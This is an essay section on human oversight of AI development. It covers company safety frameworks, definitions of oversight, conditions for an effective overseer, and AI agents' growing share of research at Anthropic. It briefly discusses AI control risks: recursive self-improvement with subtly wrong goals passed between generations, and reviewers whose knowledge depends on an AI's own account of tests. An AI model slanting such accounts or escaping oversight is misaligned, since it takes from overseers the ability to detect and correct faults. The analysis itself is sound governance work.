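Critics of safety frameworks object that the company that profits from a release also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The company can also revise the framework, and started doing so in the same month that Astra appeared to reach the Critical level. The changes it published added safeguards, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to remove them. Pentagon officials also approve weapons their own department wants, but they answer to an elected government and don't profit from the sale.

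The companies can reasonably reply that they know their models best and that a threshold fixed in law might be out of date within months. OpenAI's pauses, its monitoring costs and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also show that a company will sometimes accept a considerable loss under its own rules. But these were responses to an embarrassing break-in and heavy public attention, so they are less informative about what a company would do if it found a problem that nobody outside knew about.

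Competition makes restraint harder, as OpenAI argues, because a company that stops to improve its safeguards may lose ground to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a series of industry-wide thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

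One of the proposed measures of progress is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each piece of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Companies could compare results only if they used the same text and divided it into pieces in a comparable way. Perplexity doesn't measure danger directly, since further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI therefore wants to use it alongside other tests.

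The proposal leaves open where the thresholds would lie and what a developer would have to do to pass them. OpenAI wants AI companies to start with voluntary standards, with or without government support, and work towards international standards that determine when development should slow or stop. It also supports public institutions that would evaluate models before release. Shared voluntary standards would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage, but the companies would still write them. A public evaluator would change that only if it had access to a model early enough and a bad result could hold up the next stage.

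## Does involving people at more stages give them more control?

An evaluator who reads every test result but cannot delay a release takes part in the process without controlling it. Many annotators, raters and reviewers are in a similar position. Whether their work counts as oversight depends on the definition, and researchers and regulators don't agree on one.

### Competing definitions

The EDPS requires at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It accepts that this can happen at several stages, but considers runtime the most important. It is also stricter about runtime than most rules. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is making the decisions, even when a person signs each one.

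*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence the system or its effects. The overseer can intervene at different points in the lifecycle, for example by stopping a system, reversing a faulty decision or adjusting a setting. But the paper doesn't count performance monitoring or engineering decisions as oversight, even if the overseer also does those jobs. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, use a broader definition, under which a developer who watches for drift and retrains the model is carrying out systemic oversight.

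*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates oversight from control. Control is operational and happens before or while a system runs. Oversight either is a governance function or happens afterwards. On this view, preference training is control because it limits in advance what a model will produce, while red teaming is oversight because it finds problems that somebody then has to fix.

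The table applies three of these definitions to the same activities. Some entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Activity | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater compares outputs to train a reward model | Not oversight | Not oversight | Part of a control method |
| A red team attacks a model before release | Depends on the team's authority | Outside a definition that concerns risks in use | Oversight |
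| A clinician corrects the CT tool's result for one patient | Oversight | Real-time oversight | Usually control |
| A safety officer watches for drift | Not oversight in itself | Systemic oversight | Oversight |

Manheim and Homewood's division is not clear-cut. Red teaming takes place before release, and they describe an "active" kind of oversight in which a person watches a system in real time. They acknowledge that the label can depend on where managers draw the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line could be an outside check on the line or a human in the loop of a larger system that includes the inspection.

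More usefully, they argue that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. If testers find that the CT tool misses bleeds on scans from one make of scanner, patients are no safer until somebody retrains the tool or stops using it with that scanner.

Because oversight has so many definitions, a company can report more of it by changing only the definition. What each person knows and can do is a better guide to their control than the amount of oversight a company reports.

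### What makes an overseer effective

The four conditions that Faas and colleagues used come from Sterz and colleagues, who define them as follows:

- Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the risk. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores reviewers' objections by default.
- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge.
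- Self-control means that the person can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Someone who overrides an admissions system out of racism fails this condition, however much power and knowledge they have.

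Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for dealing with a risk. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and they do not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting.

The next table applies the conditions to five roles. The entries are typical weaknesses, and a particular job may be better or worse.

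| Role | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Can choose a label, but usually not change the category | Sees the example, but may not know how developers will use it | Suffers if the pace is too fast | May aim for the expected answer to avoid losing pay |
| Preference rater | Nudges the reward model, but cannot stop the training | Sees a few outputs, but not how the model behaves elsewhere | Suffers when many comparisons look alike | May faithfully follow a poor instruction |
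| Release reviewer | Can hold up a release, unless company leaders overrule the advice | Sees test results, but not faults the tests miss | Suffers under a launch deadline | Works for the company that profits from release |
| Runtime operator | Can stop an output or action, but rarely repair the model | Knows the case, but cannot see patterns across cases | Suffers from fatigue and interruptions | Also wants to finish the task |
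| Auditor | Can report a problem, but often cannot order a change | Sees the records that the company keeps and shares | Usually has time to think, but not to read everything | May want the company to invite them back |

Annotators and raters fall short mainly on causal power. Their choices affect the model, but this condition concerns their power over a particular risk. Suppose 40 raters supply 1,000 comparisons each, and one of them notices that the model is becoming dangerously flattering. That rater can change only 2.5% of the comparisons and cannot stop the run. Together, the raters have a great deal of influence, but they may never speak to each other.

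A release reviewer comes closest to meeting all four conditions, since holding back a model protects every future user at once. Reviewers are usually weakest on intentions, because their duties can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where a manager must select the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. Those duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper.

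The runtime operator has some power, but it is narrow, and an operator who has only a split second to override the system may have none at all. Making operators accountable can help them pay attention, but an operator who must write a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. Faas and colleagues suggest that a stimulating job with some autonomy could improve overseers' attention and intentions, although job design can't exclude people who mean harm.

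Auditors often have trouble getting evidence and getting permission to share it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is better than silent editing. But readers of the public version still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and the people who could act on an audit often have only that version.

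### When knowledge and power belong to different people

Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe one person. A company that adds five people who each lack something essential may not have added an effective overseer. For example, an annotator may know that a category is badly defined, while an executive has the power to change it. Neither can deal with the problem unless the annotator's warning reaches the executive and the executive understands it and cares.

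A simple measure that Manheim and Homewood suggest makes the same point with numbers:

share of errors corrected = coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of cases that somebody checks, detection is the share of errors in those cases that the check finds, and remediation is the share of the found errors that somebody fixes. Suppose the hospital with the CT tool rereads 20% of its scans, the second reader finds 80% of the missed bleeds in that sample, and staff reach half of those patients in time. Then 8% of all missed bleeds are treated in time (0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08).

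If the hospital raises detection to 95% by adding another expert to the rereading, the share rises only to 9.5%. Rereading twice as many scans would raise it to 16%, and so would reaching every patient in time. Adding a person helps most at the weakest stage of the process, which may not be the easiest stage to add one to.

### Moral crumple zones

Some critics go further and argue that spreading oversight makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When everyone has checked something, each person can point to somebody else, and the blame may fall on whoever was nearest to the accident. Elish (2019), whom Gaube and colleagues cite on overseers as scapegoats, called this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

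The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an operator can end up in that position. Its MCAS software adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically, and Boeing assumed that pilots would handle anything that needed judgement. According to the EDPS, the software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little information and training hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The pilots had controls but lacked epistemic access, and only people outside the cockpit could have given them the information and training they needed.

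Overseers' sense of responsibility seems to depend on having a choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Causal connection and knowledge are roughly the first two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. But the finding is about how overseers see themselves, and an employer or a court could still blame someone who felt they had no choice.

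### Humanwashing

A company can also use the presence of people to avoid scrutiny before anything goes wrong. In their critique of "humanwashing", Wilson and colleagues argue that the word "loop" hides large differences in what people do. In a control loop, a person receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. A colleague kept "in the loop" receives news but isn't expected to act on it. In a learning loop, people's feedback improves a model's later performance, but the loop isn't designed for oversight.

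They suggest asking whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect their involvement is supposed to have, and what evidence there is for that effect. A company that describes thousands of data labelers as humans in the loop can answer the first question but probably not the other two.

The law can encourage this kind of labelling. Wilson and colleagues point to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. This exclusion would have given companies a reason to mention a human without explaining what that person did. The word "solely" in the GDPR creates much the same incentive.

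The distinction between learning and control is a good first test, but one click can serve both purposes if a developer also trains the next agent on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues worried about this practice.

### Assigning the work

Spreading the work can weaken each person's effort. Suppose a single reviewer catches 60% of errors. If a second reviewer independently catches 60%, the two together catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, which is less than one careful reviewer catches alone. In this example, adding a second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 37%.

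When Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for documenting oversight on a hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility. They propose defining the roles more clearly rather than removing one of the overseers. They want organisations to give each overseer explicit tasks, goals and responsibilities, and a way to pass a problem to someone with the power to solve it. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report to the vendor.

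Sterz and colleagues' theory also allows for shared responsibility. If the overseer and the organisation using the system both have the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, both are responsible, and neither can shift all the responsibility to the other. Their definition doesn't cover responsibility that belongs only to a group, though they think it could be adapted to do so.

Manheim and Homewood propose that organisations record how each method of supervision works, which risks it addresses, which assumptions about people it relies on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The assumptions matter because they can stop being true without anyone noticing. For example, a self-driving car may be designed to hand control to a passenger in heavy rain, but this fails if the only passengers are children.

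On balance, the dilution argument counts more against vague roles than against having many roles. A moral crumple zone forms when an organisation treats only the last person in the chain as responsible. Wider oversight could help that person, provided designers and managers take on duties of their own and someone can check whether they have carried them out. It makes the problem worse if it only adds more people who sign off.

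### AI's growing share of the work

Even with clear roles, people may have less to do. They are now involved at more stages, but AI does more of the work within each one. AI feedback has replaced many human ratings, and automated checks have replaced many human approvals of agents' actions. AI is also doing more of the research that produces new models.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it the same month in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so AI helped measure its own contribution.

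Leading a piece of work is different from carrying it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, published in June, also describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of directing research, though a choice that matches the researcher's may still be wrong.

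AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had largely mastered the test fifteen months later.

How much all this speeds up AI research is less certain. METR assessed the question at Anthropic and found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

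### How Anthropic's staff spend their time

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff turned to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them.

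*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents in the research organisation worked 19 hours for every employee hour. At that ratio, an employee who works 40 hours a week has 760 hours of agents' work to account for. If each of those hours took three minutes to check, checking would take 38 of the employee's 40 hours.

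The Korean summary also reports that agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) makes the weaker claim that such waiting caused about 80% of session delays. Meanwhile, the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) sees these findings as another case of automation changing people's work instead of removing it. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. That question matters for oversight too, because an idle agent may look like waste to someone counting output when it is waiting for a person to make a decision. A company that tries to eliminate the waiting could also eliminate some of those decisions.

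### Which decisions still depend on a person?

AI can contribute to every stage, but people generally still decide what a system is for and how much risk is acceptable. The table gives typical examples.

| Stage | Work that AI can do | Decision that people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Suggest designs and next research steps | Whether to build the system, and for whom |
| Data preparation | Label examples and flag suspicious labels | What the categories mean |
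| Training | Compare outputs using written principles | What to reward, and whether to halt the run |
| Testing | Attack the system and analyse transcripts | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Deployment | Check an agent's actions | What the agent may do, and who answers for it |
| Monitoring | Detect unusual patterns | Whether to restrict, retrain or withdraw the system |

Most of the decisions in the last column require choosing between people's interests. For example, a hospital has to decide how many missed bleeds to accept in return for faster diagnoses, and a test can only estimate how many the tool will miss. An AI system could recommend an answer, and might argue for it well, but patients would still need someone to hold responsible for accepting the recommendation.

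Safety is another reason to keep people in charge of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that because researchers are uncertain about alignment, they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. If a model's goals were subtly wrong, each generation could pass the fault on, with fewer people able to notice it. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the companies automating AI development.

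Keeping the final decision may not be enough to give people control. Someone reviewing a model could have full authority to stop the release but depend on AI for the tests, the analysis and the summary of both. They would have the same causal power as before, but their epistemic access would be only as good as the AI's account. It would help if reviewers sampled the raw evidence themselves and if outside evaluators had their own access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It has proposed measuring both how much research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents.

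These safeguards need people who can tell when a plausible account is wrong, and companies may be training fewer of them. At Anthropic, junior positions fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to the Korean summary. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers there now emphasise autonomy and judgement more than technical expertise and implementation. The plants Bainbridge wrote about relied on operators who had learned the process by running it manually. AI companies can hire experienced researchers for now, but those researchers developed their judgement largely through years of doing the work that agents are taking over.
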